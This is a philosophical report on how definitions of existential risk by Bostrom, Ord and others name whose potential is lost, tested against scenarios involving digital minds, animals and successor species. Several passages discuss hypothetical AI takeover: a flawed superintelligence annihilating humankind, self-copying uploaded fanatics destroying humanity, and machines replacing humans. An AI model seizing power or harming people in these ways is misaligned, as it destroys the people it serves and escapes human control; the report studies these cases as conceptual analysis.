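# Whose potential is lost: the subjects named in definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk

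## What a definition of existential risk has to name

An existential catastrophe is an extinction, or another event that destroys about as much future potential as an extinction would. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* by sorting dangers according to how many people they reach and how badly they hurt each person. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. "Terminal" does not have to mean death. Bostrom's examples for a single person include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, which leave the person alive but without most of what life had to offer.

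The same could happen to a whole world. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes two cases. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population barely surviving, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the other, technology makes a totalitarian regime permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, adds a case in which a superintelligent AI takes all power away from humans but keeps the species going, much as humans have done with giant pandas.

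Global catastrophic risk is a looser idea, meaning a risk of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover. The publicity for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), uses the phrase "death and destruction on a global scale". A world war with conventional weapons would qualify, as would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, which Bostrom's 2002 paper classes as horrible but endurable. Some authors also set a threshold, usually a number or share of human deaths.

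### Why the wording matters

Definitions in this field can affect what people prioritize. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, proposes a rule of thumb, maxipok, for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, which is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, where an OK outcome is any future without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers this as an aid to setting priorities and grants that morality has other ends too. But under maxipok, any future outside the definition of existential catastrophe counts as OK, however grim it may be for somebody the definition overlooks, and the rule gives a person who follows it to the letter no reason to aim for a kinder one.

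Changing a few words can also reorder priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares maxipok with the narrower aim of maximising the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people mean them to pursue) at the top of his list of things to work on. Under the narrower aim, that work would no longer belong at the top, because an AI takeover that killed every human would still leave a civilisation of human origin, made up of machines.

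The size of the potential loss depends on which minds are counted. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. This is the most conservative figure in Bostrom's FAQ. If humans spread through the part of the universe they could reach, Bostrom's lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, as working copies of human brains, the lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years of experience, which is 10²⁰ times as much. These exponents are uncertain, but if they are anywhere near right, a definition that excluded minds on computers would miss nearly everything an existential catastrophe could destroy.

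### Bearers and beneficiaries

Most definitions of existential catastrophe name a being or group whose survival or potential is lost. This report calls that being or group the definition's *bearer*. In Bostrom's definition, the bearer is "Earth-originating intelligent life". In Ord's, it is humanity, in the phrase "humanity's longterm potential". Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord's joint definition mentions only a loss of expected value and names no bearer.

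A separate question, easily confused with this one, is whose good or bad fate makes the future worth having or dreading. A *beneficiary* is any being whose fate counts in this way, whether or not it is also a bearer.

Pet trusts show the difference. An owner leaves money to a trustee, who manages it for a pet such as a dog. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *760 ILCS 3/408*, the state's law on such trusts, the trustee may not put the money to personal use unless the trust document expressly allows it. The legal website FindLaw explains that an animal has neither the legal standing nor the practical ability to enforce the trust's terms.

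The arrangement needs a living, competent trustee, but it exists for the sake of the dog. The trustee is a bearer and the dog is a beneficiary. The need for a living trustee doesn't mean that only trustees matter, nor does the arrangement's purpose mean that the dog could do the trustee's job.

The comparison is imperfect. A trustee in such a case typically isn't one of the people the money is for, whereas humans are surely among those the future is for, so humanity is both a bearer and a beneficiary. A court can also replace a trustee who dies, but it is far less clear whether anything could take over from humanity, and the definitions differ on this.

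*Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, draws much the same distinction, between those whose potential is at stake and those whose welfare that potential might serve. The distinction matters because a definition can give a group one role without the other. It could include chickens only as beneficiaries, so that their suffering would make the future worse but their survival would not be what was at risk. It could include digital minds in both roles, so that they could carry on after humans and their happiness would count as well. It could exclude a group from both roles. It could also, coherently, accept machines as heirs to humanity's potential even if nothing went well or badly for the machines themselves.

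### Agents, patients and minds on computers

The trustee in the example is a moral agent, a being that can be guided by moral reasons. The dog is a moral patient, an entity that matters morally for its own sake (Long, Sebo and colleagues, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, 2024). Most adult humans are both. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

The terms "agent" and "patient" overlap with "bearer" and "beneficiary", but they describe what a being is like, whereas "bearer" and "beneficiary" are roles in a definition, and its writer decides who fills them. A writer might well choose humanity as the bearer because humans are moral agents, but a reader could accept that reason and still ask who the beneficiaries are.

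Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is the most common criterion for being a moral patient. These experiences include pain, pleasure, emotion and any others that feel good or bad to the one who has them, according to *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026). Sentience in this sense requires slightly more than consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a being might have only experiences that feel neither good nor bad, in which case it would be conscious but not sentient.

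*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* adopts the view that sentience is necessary and sufficient for being a moral patient. Long and colleagues, however, see a realistic possibility that robust agency, which involves certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions, would be enough by itself. If so, a machine that felt nothing could still matter for its own sake. This report doesn't settle the disagreement, which complicates one of the scenarios below.

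A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be a copy of a human brain or an artificial system that resembles no brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reserves the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The term has the same meaning here, so a computer system that feels nothing does not count as a digital mind, however intelligent it is.

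Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk entirely, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the freer civilisation has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0, the expected value without the world government is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0, or 99. With the world government, the value is certain to be 95, so the riskier path has the higher expected value.

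The formula takes the value of 100 as given. If the freer civilisation also kept billions of animals in misery for ever, 100 might be right for someone who counted only humans but much too high for someone who counted the animals too. Anyone who calculates an expected value has already decided, perhaps without noticing, who the beneficiaries are.

### Five test scenarios

Two definitions can agree about an asteroid that sterilises the planet and still disagree about a great deal. The disagreements show up in stranger cases, and five of them are enough to bring out most of what matters:

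1. Conscious digital minds replace humans, and the digital minds flourish.
2. Capable machines replace humans, and the machines feel nothing.
3. Humans flourish while vast numbers of digital minds suffer, permanently.
4. Humans flourish and leave other animals to suffer, permanently.
5. Humans die out, and another species on Earth later develops language and science.

These scenarios are thought experiments, not forecasts. Each one stipulates the facts that would be hardest to establish in real life, especially who feels what. In practice, people might face scenario 2 while believing they were in scenario 1. That would be a serious problem for them, but it doesn't make the scenarios less useful for testing a definition.

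In Scenarios 1 and 2, no humans remain and something highly capable carries on, perhaps doing science and settling other planets. The scenarios differ only in whether anyone is there to enjoy it. In either one, humans might hand over gradually and willingly, or they might die in a takeover, which would be an atrocity whatever came afterwards. The test concerns the long future that follows.

Greaves observes that an AI without sentience might create large numbers of beings of some other kind who live very well. That would make scenario 2 an indirect version of scenario 1, so scenario 2 also stipulates that the machines never do this. Someone who thinks robust agency is enough for moral patienthood may still hold that the machines matter. For everyone who ties moral patienthood to sentience, scenario 2 contains a great deal of activity but no one who benefits from it.

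In scenarios 3 and 4, humans survive with their potential intact, so if there has been a catastrophe, it has happened to somebody else. Permanence matters in both scenarios because if the suffering ended after a century and the victims' descendants lived well, the episode might look more like the harms that Bostrom calls endurable.

Scenario 3 is less far-fetched than it may sound. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% probability that someone will have created them by 2100. If the first digital mind is an AI system created by 2040, the median estimates suggest that within five years of its creation, digital minds could collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.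 These figures deserve some scepticism because, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.

The respondents disagreed about whether life would be good or bad for digital minds overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. The optimists pointed out that designers could build digital minds for well-being and that such minds might be able to modify themselves. The pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Scenarios 1 and 3 are extreme versions of these two expectations, but humans are gone only in scenario 1.

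The number of subjects could also grow quickly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how many subjects a single AI system supports. If the relevant kind of AI system were conscious, it might support one subject for every active conversation. A popular system would then support an enormous population that its owners could delete, retrain or punish without breaking any law.

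Scenario 4 is easier to imagine because it continues what already happens. Factory farming, animal research and similar industries kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates and trillions of invertebrates every year, according to Long and colleagues. In the scenario, suffering among animals, on farms or in the wild, never stops, and humans prosper alongside it. It resembles scenario 3 with different victims, but a definition need not treat the two alike. Digital minds might be able to reason, govern themselves and build a civilisation, so they are candidates for the role of bearer in a way that hens are not. A definition that counted a group as beneficiaries only if it could also be a bearer would exclude hens but might include digital minds.

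Scenario 5 is about who counts as a successor. In scenario 1 humans may well have built the minds that replace them, or at least those minds' ancestors. In scenario 5 humans disappear and then, perhaps millions of years later, a lineage of animals independently develops language and science. *Are existential risks just about humanity* mentions the related possibilities that such a species might arise after humans had left the Earth for good, or that intelligent life might already exist elsewhere. An Earth species is the sharper test because it shares a planet and a tree of life with humans but inherits nothing from human civilisation. The scenario also leaves open whether the newcomers would treat one another and everything else well or be worse than humans ever were.

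## Bostrom: "Earth-originating intelligent life"

The phrase dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the concept of existential risk. That paper defines an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) keeps the phrase but rewords most of the definition around it. In the new wording, an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent, drastic loss of "its potential for desirable future development". The 2013 wording remains in use, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review article in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, repeats it almost word for word.

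### What changed between 2002 and 2013

Bostrom's 2013 definition specifies "premature" extinction because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, and a definition that counted every extinction would make an existential catastrophe certain. He had already exempted that sort of ending in 2002, though in the discussion rather than the definition, on the grounds that humanity would by then have realised a good part of its potential. Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the feasible maximum. If a civilisation matures, does well for billions of years and ends only when physical limits make survival impossible, Bostrom counts that as an existential success.

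The word "desirable" appears earlier, in Bostrom (2009), *The Future of Humanity*, which still refers to annihilation but ties potential to "future desirable development". In 2002 the value judgement was in the four classes of existential risk rather than in the definition itself. In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, a society of far more capable and longer-lived beings that humans might become. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

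The 2013 paper divides existential risks into four new classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that permanently wastes most of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

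When Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, he weakened the connection to human beings. The 2002 paper describes posthumans as something "we" might become, whereas technological maturity is a level of productivity and control over nature, regardless of who has it.

The new classes also differ in whether applying them requires a value judgement. Extinction and stagnation don't require one, since they depend only on whether the civilisation matured. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination do, because nobody can say that most of the value went to waste without a view about what is valuable. Bostrom accepts this and compares existential risk to "democracy". A jar of pebbles plainly isn't a democracy, but nobody can classify some other cases without taking a stand on values.

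Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, raises a more basic objection. A transhumanist might hold that life fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, and an anarcho-primitivist that it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres sees no fact that could settle who is right. The objection also applies to the 2013 wording, which would count a world of contented hunter-gatherers that lasted until the sun overheated the Earth as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, without anyone having to show that something better had been available.

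### The three words

"Earth-originating" refers to where life began, so settlers on Mars would qualify, as would their descendants around another star. Aliens would not, and both papers present them as a danger. The 2002 paper describes a hostile civilisation with better technology slowly conquering a human one that has spread across galaxies. The 2013 paper suggests that outside adversaries, either aliens or whoever might be running our world as a simulation, could be the main source of subsequent ruination. Even if the conquerors flourished afterwards, their success wouldn't undo the catastrophe.

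Bostrom didn't define "intelligent" until 2013, when he explained it in note 13 as "capable of developing language, science, technology, and cumulative culture". No known non-human animal meets that standard. Torres asks whether a decades-long volcanic winter that killed every human but spared the chimpanzees would be an existential catastrophe, given that chimpanzees are surely intelligent in some sense. Torres doesn't discuss note 13, under which the answer is fairly clearly yes, because chimpanzees can't do science.

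The phrase "capable of developing" is somewhat loose. The descendants of chimpanzees might develop all four things on the list over millions of years, and Bostrom thinks intelligent life would be less likely to return if the great apes died out along with humans. But intelligent life can only return if it has gone away, so chimpanzees seem to be possible ancestors of a future bearer without being bearers themselves.

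Note 13 can also exclude humans. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes people's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or scientific discovery. Finneron-Burns uses the case to argue that humanity can end while humans go on living. Bostrom's criterion appears to give the same result. If nobody could ever recover, no intelligent life in the sense of note 13 would remain, even if billions of people were still alive.

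The note doesn't mention feeling, so a machine that could talk, do science, build things and pass on what it learned would be intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if it had no experiences. Greaves later considers a version of the phrase that adds "sentient".

"Life" is the hardest of the three words to interpret, since neither paper defines it and people don't ordinarily call computers alive. Several passing remarks suggest that Bostrom doesn't restrict it to biology. In the 2013 FAQ, Bostrom discusses the possibility of humans merging with intelligent machines or replacing themselves with them, and calls the results "new life forms". The 2013 paper attributes "potentially unlimited life spans" to agents that exist only as software. In note 14 of that paper, Bostrom counts a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines as technologically mature.

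One of the bangs listed in the 2002 paper is that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. In that case, everyone who believes they have a biological brain is actually a mind running on a computer, yet Bostrom still treats the shutdown as an extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. So running on a computer can't be enough to disqualify a mind. This is weaker evidence about machines that never resembled humans, because simulated people have human memories and believe they have human bodies. Note 14 is also limited as evidence, because it is about maturity, and a machine civilisation might be mature without being alive. No single remark settles the question, but together they make a purely biological reading hard to defend.

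### Two senses of "humanity"

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom stipulates that "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life and not the species *Homo sapiens*, because the boundaries of a biological species need not match anything worth valuing. If people evolved or engineered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, the change might be very desirable. Permanently preventing any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

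Bostrom doesn't keep to his stipulated meaning of "humanity". In Section 2.1, on human extinction, he asks whether "a new intelligent species would evolve on our planet" to fill the niche left by "an extinct humanity". Under the stipulation, the new species would itself be humanity, because it would be Earth-originating intelligent life, so it could not replace an extinct humanity.

The passage makes sense again if the phrase names a lineage, covering the intelligent life that exists now along with its descendants and creations. The phrase could instead describe anything intelligent from Earth, whether or not it has a connection to humans. This descriptive reading is closer to the words, but the lineage reading fits better with how Bostrom uses them. In section 2.1, he counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if something else evolves later. In 2009,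 he wrote that the fate of a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity".

*Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes that remark and replaces Bostrom's phrase with "humanity or its descendants" because of the same problem. Bostrom probably meant this, but a reader couldn't tell from the definition alone.

Both papers also follow the definition with a looser paraphrase. In the 2002 paper, an existential risk is one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". In the 2013 paper, it is one that jeopardises "the entire future of humankind". Torres takes the 2002 paraphrase as a sign of a second definition, about *Homo sapiens* alone, and objects that an event can be an existential catastrophe under one definition but not the other. In Torres's example, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species, *Gedanken experimentus*.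 *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, which is an existential catastrophe under the narrow definition, even though there seems to be nothing to regret. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction, and notes that the official definition avoids it.

Torres's reading of Bostrom seems a little harsh. The paraphrase comes directly after the definition, where it looks like shorthand, and the 2002 paper had already described a global risk as one to humankind "and our successors". The passage about an extinct humanity would have supported Torres's complaint better, because it depends on the narrow sense.

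### Machines that replace humans

Bostrom's 2002 paper gives conflicting signals on whether machines that replaced humans would continue Earth-originating intelligent life or end it. It defines a bang as an event in which such life goes extinct, and its examples include a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. When someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. That device came from Earth, is highly intelligent and still exists, so the example is a bang only if the device does not count as intelligent life.

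A flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. For an outcome to be a shriek, somebody must have attained a form of posthumanity. In note 11 Bostrom says that a superintelligence might itself count as a form of posthumanity, unless it was of a very limited kind. So the same sort of machine seems to be excluded from the bearer of potential in one part of the paper and included in another. Perhaps Bostrom means the shriek to cover cases in which humans survive under the machine's rule, but his one-sentence entry doesn't specify this.

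By 2013, Bostrom's account leaned more towards including machines in "Earth-originating intelligent life". His example of a flawed realization is a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and the machines lack consciousness. Flawed realization covers cases in which humanity *reaches* technological maturity, so if replacement by machines ended humanity beforehand, the example would belong under human extinction. Humans may reach maturity first and disappear afterwards, but the text does not require that order, and note 14 allows a machine civilisation to be mature in its own right. The natural conclusion is that the bearer of the potential need not go extinct when machines replace biological intelligence, even if the machines feel nothing.

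The FAQ takes the same view, at least of machines that have a quality of life. Humans replacing themselves with intelligent machines "would not necessarily mean" that an existential catastrophe had happened, although it might if the machines' quality of life was far inferior. The phrase "replace ourselves" suggests a choice, but Bostrom's test depends only on how well the machines live, and neither definition includes a condition about consent.

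A takeover would still be an extinction if the machine designed a lethal virus, released it and then rusted away, because no intelligent life would remain. The giant calculating device is harder to classify. It can do mathematics and engineering, but it is unclear what cumulative culture would mean for a single machine with a single goal. Note 13 requires only the capability for such culture, and a machine that could copy itself and pass on its discoveries might have that capability without using it.

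Extinction is automatically an existential catastrophe, but whether an outcome counts as flawed realization depends on a judgement of value. Moving machine replacement from extinction to flawed realization therefore means that machines could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe.

Torres gives a case of this kind, the Problem of Bad Extinction. Scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist, copying it onto a computer. The uploaded mind makes many copies of itself, which improve themselves until they are as far above humans as humans are above guinea pigs. They keep the extremist's beliefs and quickly destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and achieved more than humans ever could have. Torres concludes that by Bostrom's official definition no existential catastrophe has occurred, which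 seems absurd.

One reply draws on a similar case among the shrieks in Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which a single upload gains enormous power and shapes the world to its own preferences. Bostrom expects the result to contain only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. A cosmos full of fanatics might fall short in the same way. But Torres has stipulated that the fanatics thrive, and by the 2013 paper's standards a thriving future is a flawed realization only if most of the possible value is missing. Otherwise, Torres is right about what the definition implies.

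How serious a problem this is depends on the definition's purpose. The murder of every living human would be monstrous under almost any moral view, but a term for lost futures doesn't have to cover every monstrous act. Even so, a reader who comes to the subject fearing that machines will kill everyone might be surprised that this could happen without counting as an existential catastrophe.

Torres tentatively suggests specifying the affected group as "either our current population or any future population that we care about". A violent takeover then counts as a catastrophe because it destroys the current population, while gradual evolution into something better doesn't. But if people today don't care about digital minds, this definition excludes them, even if they can feel. A footnote extends the group to populations we *would* care about if we knew about them, but this still leaves out those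 we know about and don't care about.

### Whose good counts

The future of unconscious machines counts as a catastrophe because no one would benefit from it. Bostrom describes it as wealthy and capable, "yet in a relevant sense uninhabited". The appendix to the 2002 paper already explained how such a world might come about without anyone wanting it. Minds that can copy themselves evolve very fast. Those that devote some of their resources to things they enjoy but that bring no competitive advantage lose ground to those that devote everything to growth. In the end only the most productive activities remain, and those may involve no consciousness. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, discusses this kind of future at more length and argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution.

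The 2013 paper uses the term "unconsummated realization" for any future that has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. A future without consciousness is the extreme case. In other cases, there might be far less consciousness than a better use of resources would have produced, or vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. The minds might also be very happy while "some other crucial ingredient" is missing, so Bostrom leaves room for values other than happiness.

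Digital minds are clearly among the beneficiaries, and Bostrom's estimates allow for far more life in digital minds than in biological humans. In the notes behind the estimates, Bostrom assumes that one star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ copies of human brains at once. Over an average stellar lifetime of five billion years, they would have 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience. For biological humans, Bostrom assumes one habitable planet for every thousand stars, each supporting the same 10¹⁸ years of human life as the Earth. That makes an average of 10¹⁵ years per star. This difference per star accounts for the factor of about 10²⁰ between the estimates for the whole reachable universe.

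Bostrom's argument for prioritising existential risk works without digital minds. Even on the most cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, all of them human and on Earth, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. But digital minds do affect which futures count as failures. Suppose that humans spread through the universe and live wonderful biological lives, but choose never to create a digital mind. If value is simply the sum of good lives, as Bostrom assumes for most of the paper, this civilisation achieves about one part in 10²⁰ of the value it could have. Bostrom counts a future that realises only a small part of the available value as a flawed realization, so this one would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't spell out this conclusion, and describes the assumption about value as a simplification, but it follows from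 what the paper says. People who value human civilisation as it is may find it hard to accept.

Non-human animals are missing from these sums, which cover only human lives and copies of human brains. They are also hard to find in the paper's diagram of risks, which plots scope against severity. A global risk affects "the entire human population or a large part thereof", and a pan-generational risk affects humanity over almost all future generations. Digital minds that could do science might just fit these definitions, given the broad sense of "humanity", but animals such as hens can't. A disaster that harmed only non-human animals would therefore have no scope, however many it harmed. The diagram includes the loss of a beetle species as an example of a harm too slight to notice, which is accurate for its effect on people.

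An existential catastrophe might even be good for the beneficiaries. In 2002, Bostrom's definition of a bang included the condition that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it would be better not to exist, then collective suicide shouldn't count as an existential disaster. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom drops this condition and counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value regard a particular extinction as fairly benign. He also denies that an existential catastrophe must be bad all things considered, since one might be beneficial by preventing a worse one. So someone who thinks that humans do more harm than good to other animals can agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe and still think it would be an improvement.

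### The five scenarios

Scenario 1, where flourishing digital minds replace humans, is not an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition as long as the minds do well enough compared with what was possible, not just compared with people today. A small colony of happy machines that never grew might achieve almost none of what was possible.

Anyone deciding beforehand whether to hand the future to machines also couldn't be sure that the machines would be conscious. Bostrom compares uncertain dangers to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell, the cave is unsafe to enter, even if it is in fact empty. He extends this reasoning to uncertainty about values. The plan could therefore be an existential risk when people adopted it, even if it later turned out very well.

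Scenario 2 is nearly the same as Bostrom's example of unconsummated realization. The machines can do science and build things, so the bearer has survived, but nobody is there to benefit. Bostrom puts "arguably" in front of the claim that no morally relevant beings would remain. Someone who thinks robust agency is enough for moral patienthood could use that qualification to argue that scenario 2 is not a catastrophe.

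In scenario 3, humans flourish while vast numbers of digital minds suffer. If the digital minds can reason and build a culture, they belong to "humanity" in the paper's broad sense, so most of humanity suffers forever. If they are simpler, more like digital mice, they can only be beneficiaries. Their suffering could still make the future a flawed realization, since it might easily outweigh the humans' happiness. Either way, scenario 3 can count as an existential catastrophe under the definition.

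Bostrom's classification does not distinguish how much worse than extinction a scenario might be. The highest level of severity in the diagram is "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. In note 6, Bostrom mentions that one could add a "hellish" level for conditions much worse than death and a "cosmic" scope for disasters that destroy the ability of the reachable universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings, but he explores neither. Maxipok has the same gap. The rule would not help someone choose between a 1% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of endless torture for trillions of digital minds, because it treats both outcomes simply as not OK.

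Scenario 4, with permanent animal suffering, depends on note 23, where Bostrom says that humans might have responsibilities to animals, on Earth and possibly elsewhere. If helping animals that suffer in nature is an important value, a civilisation that matured without helping them could be a flawed realization. The note is about wild animals and doesn't mention farms. But if failing to help animals could make a realization flawed, deliberately keeping them in misery could hardly be better.

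Whether this works in practice depends on which estimate of the future one uses. If, for illustration, 10¹⁸ animals were suffering on Earth at any moment and this continued for a billion years, the total would be 10²⁷ years of animal suffering. Even if a year of an animal's suffering counted for only a millionth as much as a year of human happiness, this total would outweigh 10¹⁸ years of human life on Earth a thousand times over. But it would be negligible compared with 10⁵⁴ years of happy digital life, and failing to relieve it would waste almost none of the available value.

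So if value is a simple sum, scenario 4 is a catastrophe in a small future but not in a very large one, unless settlers take suffering animals with them to other planets. Note 23 is attached to a sentence about duties, in a part of the paper about ethical outlooks other than utilitarianism, so Bostrom may have in mind an obligation that doesn't weaken as the rest of the future grows.

Bostrom counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, which includes Scenario 5, where another species develops language and science after humans have died out. Bostrom also argues that a successor species is far from certain to appear, and might lack the qualities we have reason to value. Those are good reasons to fear human extinction in advance, but they don't explain why it should still count as a catastrophe if a successor does appear and builds something wonderful.

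If humans died out and an intelligent species later evolved from chimpanzees, the extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe on the descriptive reading, because Earth would again have intelligent life with a future and the loss of potential would not be permanent. On the lineage reading it would count however well the new species did, because that species would inherit nothing from humans. The lineage reading therefore allows a machine built in a human laboratory to carry on what the definition protects, while excluding a species whose body and brain are much like ours.

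## Ord: "humanity's longterm potential"

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this destruction. The definition is much shorter than Bostrom's and uses a single familiar word, "humanity", for the subject whose potential is lost. Someone who read only this definition might think that Ord cared only about humans.

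Ord rules that reading out almost immediately, in an explanation that Michael Aird quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis. Ord's focus on humanity is "not supposed to exclude" anything else of value, including nature, non-human animals, whatever comes after our species, and beings on other worlds. He names humans because they are the only known beings "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument", who can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If humans fail, this "upwards force" vanishes. If humans "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them.

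A being is a bearer if it is human, or if it is a moral agent that exists because of something humans did. The requirement for beneficiaries is much weaker: their fate must have value. Animals are therefore beneficiaries but not bearers. Digital minds are beneficiaries if their lives can go well or badly, but they are bearers only if they can respond to moral reasons and exist because of something humans did, which excludes even moral agents built by aliens.

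Ord describes potential as belonging to humanity as a group: it is what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human". He can't mean to apply the moral standard to each human separately, because newborn babies are part of the group but would fail the standard, since they can't yet act on reasons. His explanation leaves open whether a digital population could qualify in the same way if it had a few moral agents among a great many minds that can feel but aren't moral agents.

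### Humans as stewards

In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord returns to the question of why humans get this role. He describes humanity as "a steward" of the universe's value rather than "the sole value of the universe". A steward's position is close to that of the trustee in a pet trust. If humans had never emerged, he argues, chimpanzees would not have taken on the job of sharing resources fairly among species or reducing the suffering on the planet.

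In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord adds that the sun is slowly getting brighter. Unless humans intervene, the Earth will be too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years, and every other species will die out. Ord thinks that blocking about 1% of incoming sunlight, and roughly another 1% for each further billion years, could keep the planet habitable for the sun's remaining life of about seven billion years. Humans might also carry the biosphere to planets around other stars. On this argument, other animals have a stake in human survival even though the definition doesn't name them.

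The argument depends on the assumption that a longer-lived biosphere would be good for the animals in it. If most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy themselves, several billion more years of wild animals would make things worse. Ord grants that human choices could affect other species "for better or for worse". Humanity could be a bad steward even though its ability to respond to moral reasons qualifies it for the role.

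### Three machines

Ord discusses digital successors on the Future of Life Institute podcast. If humans created artificial intelligences to replace them, he would count those beings as long as they could fulfil humanity's potential by realising one of the best futures within reach. He calls such successors "our rightful heirs". He would not count a successor with "very little value".

In the book, a successor has to be a moral agent, whereas in the podcast it has to be able to bring about a very good future. Most beings that pass either test will pass both, but a few unusual machines would pass only one.

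Data centres might one day be full of digital minds that can feel but cannot reason morally, each about as happy and as thoughtful as a contented dog. These minds would be beneficiaries. If a pandemic killed all the humans and the computers kept running, the bearer would be gone by the test in the book, and probably by the test in the podcast too, because none of these minds could notice that the power supply was failing, let alone work out how life could be better.

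But suppose that humans spent centuries thinking about what to do with the future and decided that this digital paradise was the best use of it. They built it to maintain itself, and then died out. If they were right, that future would be humanity's achievement and would fulfill its potential. The same digital minds could therefore be what is left after a catastrophe or the result of a great success, depending on whether humanity could have done much better.

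The giant calculating device in Bostrom's 2002 paper is a different case because it can do mathematics and engineering but doesn't respond to moral arguments. By the book's test it isn't a moral agent, so it can't inherit humanity's potential, and a takeover in which it kills everyone is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition is less clear about this case.

The word "ignores" could also describe a machine that understands moral arguments and could be persuaded by them, but disregards them. Many humans behave like this, and Ord doesn't exclude them from humanity. If responsiveness is a capacity, this machine has it however badly it behaves, while a machine that can only recite moral arguments without understanding them does not.

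Torres's fanatics, the copies of a religious extremist who wipe out humanity and then thrive, are a borderline case. Ord explains "rightful" heirs by what the successors could achieve, not by how they came to inherit, so the murders alone don't exclude the fanatics. A better reason to exclude them is that their beliefs never change. If no argument could ever persuade them, they no longer respond to moral reasons, and they have closed off every future that their creed forbids. On that reading, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, which is the answer Torres found missing from Bostrom's definition.

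In scenario 1, flourishing digital minds replace humans. By Ord's standards, this is not an existential catastrophe if the minds are moral agents and could realise one of the best available futures. He hopes humans would choose any such change deliberately, and compares a good change to a caterpillar that has to become a butterfly to fulfil its potential. A bad choice would be another existential risk. But the definition does not require consent, so a violent handover to successors who met those conditions would not count as an existential catastrophe either.

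The last machine reasons morally but feels nothing. One might doubt that such a machine is possible, since understanding why pain matters may require having felt it. If it is possible and humans gave rise to it, it counts as part of humanity, because Ord's explanation mentions moral agency and not sentience. For anyone who ties moral patienthood to sentience, a world containing only these machines would have moral agents but no moral patients. But the machines would understand that good lives are worth having and could create beings to live them, so humanity's potential might be wholly intact.

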